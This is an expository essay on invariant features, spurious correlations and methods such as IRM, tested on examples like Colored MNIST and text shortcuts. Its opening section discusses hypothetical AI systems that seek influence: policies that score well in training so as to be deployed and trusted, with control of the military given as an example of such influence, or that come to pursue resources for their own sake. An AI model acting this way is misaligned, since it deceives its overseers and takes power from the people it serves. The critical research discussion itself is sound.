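# Invariant features across training environments and what learners end up encoding

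## The argument that learners absorb whatever never changes

People want status and resources in societies that otherwise have little in common. A village farmer and a city lawyer live by different rules, yet both care what others think of them and want more to fall back on. A common explanation from evolutionary psychology, the study of how natural selection shaped the mind, is that these wants helped people survive and raise children almost wherever they lived.

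Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed this explanation. A modern AI system gets its behaviour from training, which tries the system on a huge number of very different tasks and adjusts it step by step towards whatever scored well. If gaining resources or outdoing rivals helped in all of them, the system might develop a lasting tendency to do those things, though nobody asked for it. How seriously to take this depends on what learners do with whatever stays the same in their experience while everything else changes.

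### Cows on grass, camels on sand

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard illustration, an imagined neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers) that learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow photographs show green pasture and most of the camel photographs show desert. The network makes few errors in training but then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach, because it has learned to call green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel".

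In this literature, an environment is one source of training experience with its own statistics, such as the photographs from one country, a game level, a task or an ancestral habitat. A feature is a property of the input or situation that a learner can detect and act on, such as the colour of the ground or the shape of the animal. Arjovsky and colleagues suppose that 80% of the cows stand on green pasture in one environment and 90% in another. If the camels stand on sand in the same proportions, with the remaining cows on sand and the remaining camels on pasture, a rule based only on the ground is right 80% of the time in one country and 90% in the other, or 85% when equal amounts of data from each are pooled. The same rule misclassifies every cow on a beach. The difference between 80% and 90% is the only evidence in these figures that the ground is the wrong feature to use, and the usual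 practice of shuffling all the photographs together removes that evidence.

A feature is invariant if its relation to the right answer, or to success, is the same in every environment under consideration. It is spurious if it predicts success in training but its relation to success can change elsewhere. The worry about AI concerns features that meet both definitions, because their relation to success is the same in every training environment but breaks in some environment that training didn't include. If every cow in both countries had stood on grass, comparing the countries would not have shown that grass is an unreliable sign of a cow.

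More variety therefore does not always help. Photographs of cows at dusk, in rain and from behind add only surface variety, because the cows are still on grass. Photographs of cows on beaches add relevant variation by changing how often cows appear with grass.

Larger models and datasets have not eliminated the problem. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) describes links between objects and backgrounds, such as zebras with grassland and sharks with water, as a dominant source of spurious correlations in vision-language models, which learn from images and text together. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) covers 194 such models from 16 families and finds that the size and curation of the training data predicted robustness more reliably than model scale. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large models on 1,364 questions built around 124 kinds of spurious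 correlation, and the best model answered only 37.1% correctly. This result overstates the problem a little, because the questions were developed from ones that OpenAI's GPT-4o had already got wrong. But further training on synthetic examples that emphasised the correlations raised accuracy to 78.4%, apparently by teaching models to attend to the whole image more generally. Adding relevant variation to the training data therefore seems to help.

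### Two routes to influence-seeking

A policy is the rule, usually a trained network, by which an agent chooses its actions. Reward is the score that training uses to strengthen or weaken behaviour, and the grader is the person, program or other model that assigns it. Influence-seeking means trying to gain or keep power, resources or control, either to achieve another goal or for their own sake.

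Christiano (2019) argues in *What failure looks like* that machine learning tries out enormous numbers of policies and keeps those that perform well. If some of these policies happen to seek influence, one that understands the world well enough can work out that scoring well can gain it influence, since people deploy and trust the systems that score well. It therefore scores well, and its score doesn't distinguish it from a policy that simply does what its designers wanted. Christiano uses "influence" to mean much more than persuasion, and in the comments he gives control of the military as a central example.

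Christiano does not know how often training would come across influence-seeking policies. They may be common among possible policies, since many different goals lead to influence-seeking while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes successful policies a little at a time, and a policy might settle into roughly the right behaviour before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. This reassures Christiano only a little, because in a policy whose grasp of the goal is still imperfect, a slightly stronger pull towards influence could improve the score as much as a slightly better grasp of the goal. On balance, Christiano finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would turn up by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would turn up almost every time even if developers worked hard to prevent it.

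One commenter on the post cited a boat-racing agent that collected power-ups instead of finishing the race. If good performance is the best way to gain influence, the boat should have finished, to keep its supervisors happy and the simulation running. The obvious reply is that Christiano's argument applies only to policies that understand they have supervisors, which the boat did not. The commenter doubted that a more detailed model of the world would change the boat's behaviour.

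Clarke, in *Sam Clarke's Shortform*, points out that this argument does not need instrumental convergence, the thesis that resources and survival are useful means to almost any goal. Training may select an influence-seeking objective directly, because policies with that objective score well and policies with random other objectives do not. However, the intended objective also scores well, so selection by score does not rule out either. A reply to Clarke questions whether an objective learned this way would extend to anything as drastic as taking planets apart. The idea still appears in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), whose threat models include a "deployment influence seeker", a system that pursues being selected for deployment by developers as an end in itself, even when this reduces its reward.

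Christiano's influence-seeker need not gain influence during training; it only has to understand that good scores lead to influence. In Richard Ngo's 2020 argument, the agent makes such gains within the training tasks. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives the rule of thumb that the more consistently a goal is correlated with reward, the more likely a policy is to learn it. A wider range of tasks breaks many accidental correlations but not those that the tasks have in common, and many real tasks require the agent to acquire resources. Training could reinforce this step so regularly that the policy comes to pursue it for its own sake. The paper lists this under spurious correlations, although the correlation might hold in every training task.

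In an exchange with Christiano under *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non-agentic AI*, Ngo expected training to supply enough data points to encourage influence-seeking. One reason it might, according to Christiano, is that developers will want systems that handle long tasks, and useful long tasks involve preparing for the future and acquiring flexible influence.

All this is conjecture about systems more capable than those of the time, and it relies heavily on a comparison with people. Ngo and colleagues liken the drive for resources to the human drive for social approval, which correlated with reproductive success in the ancestral environment. That drive also generalised, so people who evolved to seek the approval of a few local peers now seek it from strangers across the world, through channels their ancestors lacked.

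### What the human case could mean

Natural selection left people with various desires rather than a single wish for descendants. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the examples of hot meals, sharper axes and popular friends. Wanting these things helped prehistoric people reproduce, and their descendants want them for their own sake. Ngo remarks in *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non-agentic AI* that humans did not even evolve a concept of fitness. It is less clear why people want status, and there are two rival accounts.

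On one account, humans evolved a general-purpose drive because their ancestors lived in forests, in deserts and on ice, where no single fixed routine would have worked. Such a drive would work in all of these places, provided people were clever enough to figure out what it called for locally. *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* similarly describes a person as having one abstract concept as a long-term target and using intelligence to see how it applies in each place. Some people doubt that status is a basic drive. A comment under *Some possible examples of misgeneralization of status* cites Jacob Cannell's view that status stands in for "empowerment", meaning influence over future states of the world. A similar comment under *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* treats status as a resource that any creature with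 wants and a talent for strategy would discover. Another commenter disagrees with both and thinks that the genome builds in a status drive, stronger in some people than in others, on top of whatever people learn during their lives.

According to the other account, people's habitats changed, but they always lived among others who wanted the same food, mates and allies, and those who came out ahead left more descendants. This is a competitive structure, meaning that one agent's success depends on doing better than others or taking a larger share. On this account, the variety of habitats only removed habits that suited one place, such as a taste for a particular valley, and left what suited every habitat.

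These accounts lead to different predictions about AI. If variety favours general-purpose drives, a system that trains alone on enough different tasks could develop drives for resources and control without ever meeting a rival. If constant competition is the cause, solitary training should not produce a drive to outdo others, and adding more tasks would not prevent one if every task contained the same contest.

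### The premises

Written out, the argument from constant competition goes like this:

1. A learner that trains in many environments keeps what was useful in all of them.
2. Human habitats varied while competition among people stayed constant, and people came to want status for its own sake as a result.
3. AI training has a comparable constant: the tasks vary, but doing better than others, or gaining resources or control, raises reward throughout.
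4. So trained AI systems will tend to seek influence, however varied their tasks.

"Constant" can mean that a thing is always present or that a relation always holds, and only a constant relation helps a learner make predictions. Every photograph in the cow and camel collection contains an animal, so the presence of an animal does not help a learner tell cows from camels. If a feature F has the same value in every case, then P(Y | F) = P(Y), meaning that knowing F does not change the probability of the outcome Y. Arjovsky and colleagues note the extreme case of a predictor that uses no features, which is perfectly invariant but predicts weakly.

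So the mere presence of rivals in every habitat would have taught nothing about what to do. The useful fact, if it was one, is that people within each habitat differed in standing and that those with more of it left more descendants. For every habitat *e*:

P*ₑ*(success | high standing) > P*ₑ*(success | low standing)

This is weaker than strict invariance, which requires the probabilities themselves to match from one habitat to the next. For the argument about status it is probably enough that the inequality never reverses. (A thing that never varies can still leave a mark of another kind. A network that has only met upright photographs may handle upside-down ones badly, without containing anything that detects uprightness.)

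The general claim about learners is true only if the learner can detect the feature that was useful everywhere and that feature wins out over others that also raise the score. The cow network is a counterexample to the unqualified claim, because the animal's shape was useful in both countries but the network relied on the grass. "Keeps" is also vague. A feature is encoded if an observer can read it from the learner's internal state, and used if changing it changes the learner's behaviour. Neither implies that the learner wants anything. A game-playing network might track who is ahead, and act on it, without any tendency to get ahead of anyone outside the game. The conclusion requires goal misgeneralisation, in which a learner in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

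The claim about human history requires that higher standing was an advantage in nearly all the places where people evolved, and that this steady advantage produced the drive for status. The first requirement is open to doubt, since *The psychological foundations and socioecological variability of human social status* describes the human past as more politically diverse than researchers often assume. The second fails if each generation instead works out for itself that status is useful. Dependence on other people's help was presumably about as constant as competition with them, so constancy alone does not explain why an AI system would pick up the rivalry and not the cooperation.

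Robin Hanson raises a different difficulty in *We Moderns Are Status-Mad*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. Human ancestors met a limited range of environments and evolved rules that were good enough for those. The rules don't determine behaviour in new environments, and a second run of evolution could easily have produced different behaviour there. If Hanson is right, even a perfect record of what stayed constant in training would be a poor guide to what the learner does in a new environment.

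The comparison extends to AI training only if the policy encounters competition within its tasks. A network learning arithmetic never raises its reward by taking anything from another network, so it has no occasion to learn to do so. This is true even though training discards some versions of the network in favour of others, which could be called competition. Resources look like a better candidate for a constant feature than rivals, because a policy can need money, time or computing power in a task that has no opponent. But if a grader rewards a policy for gathering resources in some tasks and penalises it in others for taking more than the job required, the relation between resources and reward is not constant, and the third premise is false of that training run.

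## How comparing environments separates stable features from unstable ones

Comparing photographs from two countries was enough to show that grass is an unreliable sign of a cow. To use the same idea elsewhere, a researcher needs a test that separates stable features from unstable ones. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) proposed such a test for ordinary tables of measurements. Later researchers adapted the idea to neural networks, with mixed results.

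### Invariant causal prediction

The method starts with an outcome Y, a list of variables that might predict it, and data from several environments. It looks for a set S of those variables such that

P*ₑ*(Y | X_S) is the same in every environment *e*

where X_S stands for the values of the variables in S. Anyone who knows those values should make the same forecast of Y, with the same uncertainty, wherever the data came from.

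Let Y be the living-room temperature in identical flats across several cities. The radiator setting and the weather outside directly cause Y, and the reading on a wall thermometer is an effect of it. Cities differ in their weather, in how high people turn their radiators and in how accurate their thermometers are. These differences don't change how a room warms up, so a given radiator setting in given weather leads to the same range of room temperatures in every city. The thermometer reading is not a stable feature, because it predicts the room's temperature less precisely where thermometers are poor. The radiator setting alone isn't stable either, since the same setting goes with warmer rooms in a mild city.

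The general reason why direct causes pass is short. Suppose that

Y = g(direct causes, noise)

where the noise covers everything else that affects Y, is independent of the causes and has the same distribution everywhere. An intervention is an outside change to how a variable gets its value. Interventions on the other variables can make some combinations of causes more common, and can alter the effects of Y, but they leave g and the noise alone. For fixed values of the causes only the noise can vary, so Y has the same distribution in every environment. An intervention on Y itself breaks this. If a landlord insulates the flats in one city, the same radiator setting and weather produce warmer rooms there, and the true causes fail the test. A hidden influence on both Y and its causes can also make them fail.

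Several sets of variables may pass the test, especially if the environments are similar. The method therefore tests every possible set and reports only the variables common to all the sets that pass. If the test wrongly rejects the true set of causes at most 5% of the time, the true set passes at least 95% of the time, in which case every reported variable is a true cause. This guarantee covers only false positives, and the method may well report no variables. With a single environment it should always report none, because the empty set passes when there is nothing to compare.

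Peters and colleagues tried the method on the activity of 6,170 yeast genes. One environment consisted of 160 samples of normal yeast, and the other of strains that each lacked one gene. They held back some of the strains to check the predictions. Six of the eight cause-and-effect pairs that the method found and this data could check were right (75%), compared with 9.2% for random guessing. Only one or two of each rival method's top eight predictions were right. Eight is a small number, though, and when the researchers accepted models that fitted less well, only nine of the method's 21 predictions were right.

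The method does not specifically select features that a designer would want. If an agent needs resources to finish every training task, having resources is a cause of its success, so a search for stable predictors would keep that feature.

### A stable predictor that loses to an unstable one

Arjovsky and colleagues use a small example to show why ordinary training doesn't find the stable feature by itself. A variable X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂:

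X₁ = noise with variance *s*

Y = X₁ + noise with variance *s*

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The value of *s* is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. The best linear prediction of Y from a single variable multiplies that variable by a coefficient equal to its covariance with Y divided by its variance. For X₁, this coefficient is *s*/*s* = 1 in both environments. For X₂, it is 2*s*/(2*s* + 1), which depends on the environment.

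| Variables used | Best weights at *s* = 10 | Best weights at *s* = 20 | Mean squared error at *s* = 10 and 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| X₂ | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.91 and 0.95 |

The same equation produces X₂ in both environments, but the usefulness of X₂ as a predictor changes. A noisy copy of Y predicts Y better when Y varies more relative to the noise.

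Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average error over all the pooled data. With equal amounts of data from the two environments, ERM gives X₁ a weight of 1/16 and X₂ a weight of 15/16. This is sensible if future data will be of the same kind, since using X₁ alone gives an error more than ten times as large. But in a quiet environment with *s* = 0.1, the ERM rule has a mean squared error of 0.88, compared with 0.1 for X₁ alone and 0.2 for a rule that always answers zero. Setting X₂ to a million makes the ERM rule's error enormous but doesn't change the error of the rule based on X₁.

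Invariant causal prediction also fails on this example. The average of Y for a given X₁ is the same in both environments, but Y is more spread out around that average when *s* is 20. So with enough data, the method rejects every set of features, including X₁ alone, and identifies no causes.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues therefore ask for less. For the usual measures of error, their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), requires only that the average of Y for a given value of the feature be the same in every environment. It also lets the learner construct the feature, which matters for photographs because no single pixel makes something a cow. The formal problem is to

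minimise over Φ and *w*: Σ*ₑ* R*ₑ*(*w* ∘ Φ)

subject to: *w* is a best possible classifier on top of Φ in every training environment *e*

Φ is the representation, the part of the network that turns a raw input into features. The classifier *w* turns those features into a prediction, and R*ₑ* is the average error in environment *e*, so the sum is the total error over the training environments. Minimizing this sum without the constraint would be ordinary training. The constraint requires that a new classifier, fitted to the same features using data from any single environment, do no better in that environment than *w*.

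In the example, a representation that keeps only X₂ violates the constraint, because the best weight is 0.952 in one environment and 0.976 in the other. A representation that keeps only X₁ satisfies it with a weight of 1. A representation that discards all the inputs also satisfies the constraint, but the low-error requirement rules it out when a stable feature would give lower error.

This problem is hard to solve directly, since checking the constraint means solving a separate fitting problem for every environment each time the features change. The practical version, IRMv1, turns the constraint into a penalty:

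minimise over Φ: Σ*ₑ* [ R*ₑ*(Φ) + λ · ‖∇*w* R*ₑ*(*w* · Φ)‖² ], with the gradient at *w* = 1

Here Φ produces the prediction itself, and *w* is now just a multiplier fixed at 1. R*ₑ*(Φ) is the ordinary error in environment *e*. The gradient ∇*w* measures how quickly that error would change if we scaled all the predictions slightly up or down. If the gradient is zero, no rescaling can reduce the error in that environment. Squaring the gradient makes predictions that are too large and too small count alike, and λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the ordinary error. At λ = 0, IRMv1 is the same as ERM.

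For a linear prediction *a*X₁ + *b*X₂ in the example, the gradient is zero when

*s*(*a*² + 2*ab* + 2*b*² − *a* − 2*b*) + *b*² = 0

The left side is a straight line in *s*, so it can be zero at both *s* = 10 and *s* = 20 only if *b* = 0 and *a* is either 0 or 1. A large enough λ therefore removes X₂ completely, and *a* = 1 gives lower error than *a* = 0. In this example two environments are enough, though harder problems can require many more.

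### Colored MNIST

The original demonstration of IRM on neural networks used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues labelled the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other, then flipped each label with probability 25%, so even someone who read every digit perfectly would be right only about 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green so that colour matched the label in 80% of cases in one training environment and 90% in the other. Colour therefore predicted the label better than the digit did in both training environments. They reversed this relationship in the test environment, where colour matched the label in only 10% of cases.

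| Training method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy at test |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on images without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |

The ERM network did far worse than chance at test because it had mostly learned to use colour. IRM's training accuracy was almost 17 points lower, but its test accuracy came within about six points of the network without access to colour. It achieved this although nothing in its training identified colour as the problem. However, every image was labelled with its environment, and the task was designed so that the misleading feature varied between environments and the useful one didn't.

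The way the network was chosen also inflates the IRM score. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that the original experimenters tried random settings for IRM and kept the network with the best results, including its accuracy in the test environment. Nobody can do this when the test environment is unknown. In the 2021 paper's own tests with random settings, IRMv1 still clearly beat ERM on Colored MNIST, but the network chosen by training results alone did worse in the test environment than always answering zero.

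### What the gradient penalty lets through

Kamath and colleagues also found that IRMv1 can miss the invariance it is meant to find. They reduced Colored MNIST to two inputs, digit and colour, and a label, each with the value +1 or −1. The digit disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment. Colour disagrees with the label 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. This time the stable feature also predicts the label better, which should make the problem easier.

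Let *a* be the prediction when digit and colour are both +1, and *b* the prediction when the digit is +1 and the colour is −1. (The other two cases mirror these.) Exact IRM ignores colour, so *a* = *b* = 0.8. ERM relies on colour a little, with *a* = 0.94 and *b* = 0.45. IRMv1 with a very large penalty relies on it more, with *a* = 0.96 and *b* = 0.29. When colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time, the squared-error losses are 0.18 for exact IRM, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for IRMv1. All three still follow the digit in their yes-or-no answers, so in this case relying on colour harms confidence but not accuracy.

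The algebra shows where the bad solution comes from. For the gradient to be zero in both environments, *a* and *b* must satisfy

(*a* − *b*)(1 − 0.8(*a* + *b*)) = 0

along with another equation that fixes their size. Ignoring colour makes the left bracket zero. But any predictor with *a* + *b* = 1.25 makes the right bracket zero, however much it depends on colour. One such predictor has less training error than the predictor that ignores colour, and IRMv1 settles on it. More environments of the same kind don't help. IRMv1 gives the same answer for any number of additional environments in which colour disagrees with the label less than 28% of the time. The penalty checks only whether rescaling all the predictions would help, which is a much weaker check than refitting the classifier.

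The failure was milder with real images and networks. IRMv1 did about as well as ERM on this version of the task, rather than worse, but its shortfall was clearer in a network that processed digit and colour separately.

In another construction by Kamath and colleagues, two features both have a perfectly stable relation to the outcome, but one gives slightly less error in every training environment and more error in some other environments. Even exact IRM chooses the feature with less training error, so stability alone doesn't determine which of several stable features a learner will rely on. Kamath and colleagues also prove that a relation can hold across infinitely many training environments and still fail in environments outside the training range.

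*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (Huh and Baidya, 2022) proposes one repair for IRMv1, a method called MRI. IRM uses the average label for a given output of the network, while MRI uses the average output for a given label and compares it directly between environments. In the two-input problem, the practical version of this condition reduces to *a* = *b*, which rules out the unwanted solution. On a version of Colored MNIST in which the digit is right 90% of the time, MRI with the better of two training procedures had a test loss of 0.29, against 0.47 for IRMv1 and 0.73 for ERM. A network whose training images had colours unrelated to the label reached 0.24. MRI and IRMv1 differed mainly in loss, since their accuracies were almost equal, at 90% and 91%.

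The repair requires each label to be equally common in every environment. Neither method did much better than ERM on two collections of natural photographs, including one whose environments differ in their backgrounds. Huh and Baidya attribute this to too little overlap between the environments.

Lopez-Paz, one of IRM's inventors, concedes in *Against All Likelihood* (2026) that the evidence for its superiority over ERM "was limited". The paper attributes this to difficult optimisation and to labels that carry little information. The label "cow", for example, gives very little information about which features of a photograph a network used to arrive at it.

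### Shortcuts in text

A more favourable result appeared in November 2026. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested IRMv1 on spurious features in text, which they call shortcuts. They used three tasks: judging whether a book review was helpful, sorting news articles by topic, and telling thrillers from romances by their plots. For each task they created shortcuts in three ways:

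- They inserted a word that depended on the label.
- They let a hidden variable influence both the label and an inserted cue.
- They selected examples so that a cue and the label agreed more often than they otherwise would.

The shortcut's strength differed between the two training environments, and at test it pointed to the wrong label. IRM beat ERM on the test data in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. For example, in the book-review task with inserted words, accuracy was 11.7% with ERM and 67.2% with IRM. On data that resembled the training data, IRM did worse than ERM in all nine combinations, by 2.2 to 11.7 points.

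The next experiment used a correlation that people had not inserted, between gender and profession in online biographies. For pairs of professions, such as physician and nurse, the biographies were sampled so that gender matched the stereotype 99% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. In the test data, gender never matched the stereotype. Average accuracy over ten pairs was 43.35% with ERM and 78.78% with IRM. ERM relied on gender most when the professions were similar and the rest of the text did less to distinguish them. IRM improved accuracy on every pair, but for attorneys and paralegals accuracy rose only from 8.4% to 47.1%, still below chance.

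Shortcuts that carry meaning of their own were harder to remove. In one experiment, the name Morgan Freeman appeared mostly in positive film reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. With ERM, accuracy was 87.0% when the name matched the review's sentiment and 57.4% when it was misleading. A strong IRM penalty narrowed the gap, with accuracies of 72.6% and 67.1%, but it also lowered accuracy on reviews without an added name from 75.9% to 71.6%.

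IRM performed well in these experiments, but the conditions suited it. Grunenwald and colleagues kept the language model fixed and trained only a linear layer on top, so the experiments don't show how IRM would affect a large model's features during full training. They also built the environments so that the shortcut varied between them. Earlier studies that used naturally occurring groupings, such as genres of text, found little or no consistent benefit.

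When the shortcut is equally reliable in both environments, IRM has no instability to detect and behaves like ERM. Lopez-Paz proposes asking a language model one question in several contexts, for example from the viewpoints of different medical specialists, and keeping what the answers have in common. This method has much the same limit. It can remove mistakes that depend on how the question is framed, but not a mistake that runs through the model's entire training data, because that mistake will turn up in every answer.

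## Which variation removes a misleading feature and which does not

Comparing environments exposed X₂ only because the noise variance *s* was 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Suppose instead that *s* is 1 everywhere and the environments differ only in variables unrelated to Y. X₁ still causes Y, and X₂ is still a noisy copy of Y. In the example of the flats, the colour of the front doors would differ between cities, but the weather, radiators and thermometers would follow the same pattern in all of them.

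Arjovsky and colleagues give the best weights on X₁ and X₂ as 1/(*s* + 1) and *s*/(*s* + 1), which are then 1/2 and 1/2 in every environment. A predictor that uses both variables therefore passes the invariance test, and its error variance is 0.5, compared with 1 for X₁ alone. IRM picks the predictor with the lowest error among those that pass, so it relies on X₂ exactly as much as ERM does, no matter how many environments of this kind are added.

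| Prediction of Y | Mean squared error in every training environment | Error where X₂ is always 0 | Error where X₂ is a noisy copy of −Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ½X₁ + ½X₂ | 0.5 | 1.25 | 3.5 |
| ⅔X₂ | 0.67 | 2 | 6 |
| Always 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

All four predictions pass the test during training. Invariant causal prediction is more cautious than IRM here and reports no causes at all.

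Adding one city with worse thermometers makes IRM drop X₂, which adding a thousand cities with different doors could not do. If the noise in X₂ has a variance of 4 in that city instead of 1, the best weights there are 0.8 and 0.2. Using both variables then fails the test, and IRM uses only X₁. Whether an environment adds relevant variation or only surface variety depends on the feature. With respect to X₂, the cities with different doors add surface variety, and the city with bad thermometers adds relevant variation. With respect to X₁, the city with bad thermometers adds only surface variety, because bad thermometers don't change how X₁ relates to Y.

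### A constant relation looks like a causal one

Invariance alone cannot distinguish a cause from any other feature whose relation to the outcome is the same in every training environment. Telling them apart requires knowing how the data were produced, or changing the feature and seeing whether the outcome changes, for example by holding a match under the thermometer.

*Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (Kannangara and Dutta, 2026) studies distillation, in which a small "student" language model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Another model paraphrases each training example in several ways, changing features like sentence length and vocabulary but not the right answer. Training then gives more weight to examples on which the teacher's answer stays the same across the paraphrases. The paper's theory defines a causal signal as any signal with a consistent direction across all environments.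 So if a teacher associates Morgan Freeman with good reviews, and every paraphrase keeps his name, the name counts as causal.

The method still helps with features that the paraphrases do change. On Natural Questions, a test whose questions come from a different source than the training data, one student scored 28.2 out of 100 with standard distillation. Training on the paraphrases raised this to 51.9, and the weighting added only 0.1. However, the paraphrases also lowered the student's score on questions like those in the training data, from 70.6 to 51.4.

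Adding more paraphrases of the same kind made less difference. On a test designed to catch models that rely on superficial overlap between sentences, accuracy was 56.3% with three versions of each training example, 58.4% with five and 56.3% with six.

### How many environments are enough

Most collections of real data contain some relevant variation. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that linear IRM finds relations that hold everywhere if the training environments are numerous and different enough. Two random halves of one dataset don't count as different, because both follow the same distribution. Splitting the data by an arbitrary variable can create differences, but it can also destroy the stable relation the method is meant to find. The number of environments the proof requires grows with the number of input dimensions. Arjovsky and colleagues call this requirement pessimistic, since two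 environments were often enough in their experiments.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) gives a more precise answer for a simple model. Each item has one of two labels. Some features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while others, the environmental features, predict the label more or less strongly depending on the environment. All the features have Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise, and the learner sees a linear mixture of them, with unlimited data from each environment. Except in certain coincidental cases, IRM finds the best stable predictor if there are more training environments than environmental features. If there are the same number or fewer, some predictor that uses the environmental features passes IRM's test and has lower error than the best stable one.

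This happens because unstable features can add up to a stable one. Suppose that cow photographs in one country average 3 on a measure of grass and 1 on a measure of fences, while those in another country average 1 on grass and 3 on fences. Camel photographs have the negatives of these averages, and the noise is the same throughout. Neither grass nor fences is a stable sign of a cow, but their sum averages 4 for cows and −4 for camels in both countries, so it passes the test. Using the sum alongside the animal's shape lowers the error. If the sum separates cows from camels better than shape does, even a predictor that uses only the sum passes, and it has a lower error than one that uses only shape.

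A third country with averages of 3 and 3 would show that the sum is not constant, because its sum is 6 rather than 4. More countries would not help if their averages always added up to 4, as 2 and 2 do. The theorem excludes this kind of coincidence, but real training environments might have a constant sum for a reason, such as a common origin.

Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have far more environmental features than environments. A photograph has many incidental properties, and few datasets come from thousands of sources. But part of the problem lies with IRM. In *Iterative Feature Matching*, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) study a variant of this model in which ERM and IRM both need a number of environments roughly proportional to the number of spurious dimensions. Their own algorithm needs a number that grows only logarithmically, so having ten times as many spurious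 dimensions adds a fixed number of environments rather than requiring ten times as many.

The problem is worse when the learner receives a non-linear mixture of the features. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the stable features on inputs close to those in training and all the features elsewhere. Its IRM penalty is tiny when there are many environmental features, because it differs from the stable predictor on so few training inputs. In a sufficiently different environment it behaves like the ERM predictor almost all the time, and if the misleading correlations have reversed strongly enough there, nearly all its answers are wrong. The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and scores well on the objective, but not that training would find it.

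### Cases that more environments cannot settle

Sometimes the problem remains with any number of environments and any algorithm. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, consider linear classification in which the stable features contain all the information in the input about the label. Suppose that two body measurements separate cows from camels, with a gap between the two groups in the training data. Many straight lines through that gap fit the training data equally well. A new environment may contain animals that fall between two of these lines, and nothing in the training data favors either line. Ahuja and colleagues prove that in this setting every deterministic algorithm does worse than necessary in some possible environment.

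This impossibility result depends on new environments containing values of the stable features that never came up in training. If they don't, a misleading feature can still survive. In a simplified version of an example that Ahuja and colleagues use, shape is 0 or 1 and determines the label completely. The background is also 0 or 1, and it matches the shape more often in some environments than in others. Consider the rule

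answer 1 if shape + 0.9 × background ≥ 0.95

The rule gives the right answer for all four combinations of shape and background, so it makes no errors in any training environment and passes the invariance test even with infinitely many of them. But if a new environment has a background value of 2, the rule answers 1 whatever the shape. Although the background's relation to the label differed between training environments, this variation didn't remove the background from the rule, because using the background never caused a mistake.

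On a test problem of this type, IRM had an error rate of 45% with three training environments and 46% with six, where guessing would give about 50%. Ahuja and colleagues added a preference for simpler outputs to ordinary training and got error rates of 0% with three environments and 2% with six. The preference is based on the information bottleneck, the principle that a representation should keep as little of the input as the task allows. It can lead a learner to use a misleading feature that is simpler than the stable ones, so they also propose combining it with IRM. The combination had an error rate of 0% with three environments but 43% with six.

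### How different the environments must be

Rosenfeld and colleagues' results assume unlimited data, but Kamath and colleagues found that IRM is "extremely fragile to sampling". In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) ask how much data a learner needs, given how much the environments differ. They measure this difference with γ, which is roughly the largest gap between environments in the average value of any misleading feature, with the stable features held fixed.

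Their model is again linear and Gaussian. Of *d* dimensions in total, *k* are stable and have the same distribution everywhere, and the environments differ only in how strongly the label influences the others. If this influence is the same in every environment, γ is zero and no amount of data identifies the stable part. Otherwise, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

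*k*(*d* − *k*) / (*E*γ²)

where *E* is the number of environments. Well above this threshold the error shrinks steadily as data are added, and well below it every method has a substantial error in the worst case.

Multiplying by *E* gives the total amount of data, which is proportional to *k*(*d* − *k*)/γ². This total does not depend on the number of environments, so adding environments at the same γ only spreads the same amount of data over more sources. Doubling γ cuts the total to a quarter.

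But γ can be large because one misleading feature varies a lot while another hardly varies at all. The formula therefore also requires variation in every misleading direction. The general condition for this requires at least *d* − *k* + 1 environments, one more than the number of misleading dimensions, which agrees with Rosenfeld and colleagues. Fewer can be enough if the misleading features have a simpler structure.

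In simulations with 20 features, of which four were stable, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of correctly chosen features from 20%, the rate expected by chance, to 100%. In a separate comparison, increasing the sample from 200 to 2,000 raised the share from 70% to 100%. The simulations normally used only four environments, far fewer than the general condition requires. This probably worked because each feature was a separate column of data and not part of a mixture.

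Zhou and colleagues also describe problems in which the data contain the answer but no fast algorithm can find it. Exhaustive search finds the single stable direction from a reasonable amount of data, but it takes exponentially long. Two environments are enough to construct such a problem. The result concerns the worst case and assumes that a certain kind of search for a few relevant variables among many is hard. Related problems in computer science make this assumption plausible, but it doesn't follow from known results. In their simulations, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer samples than the best fast method.

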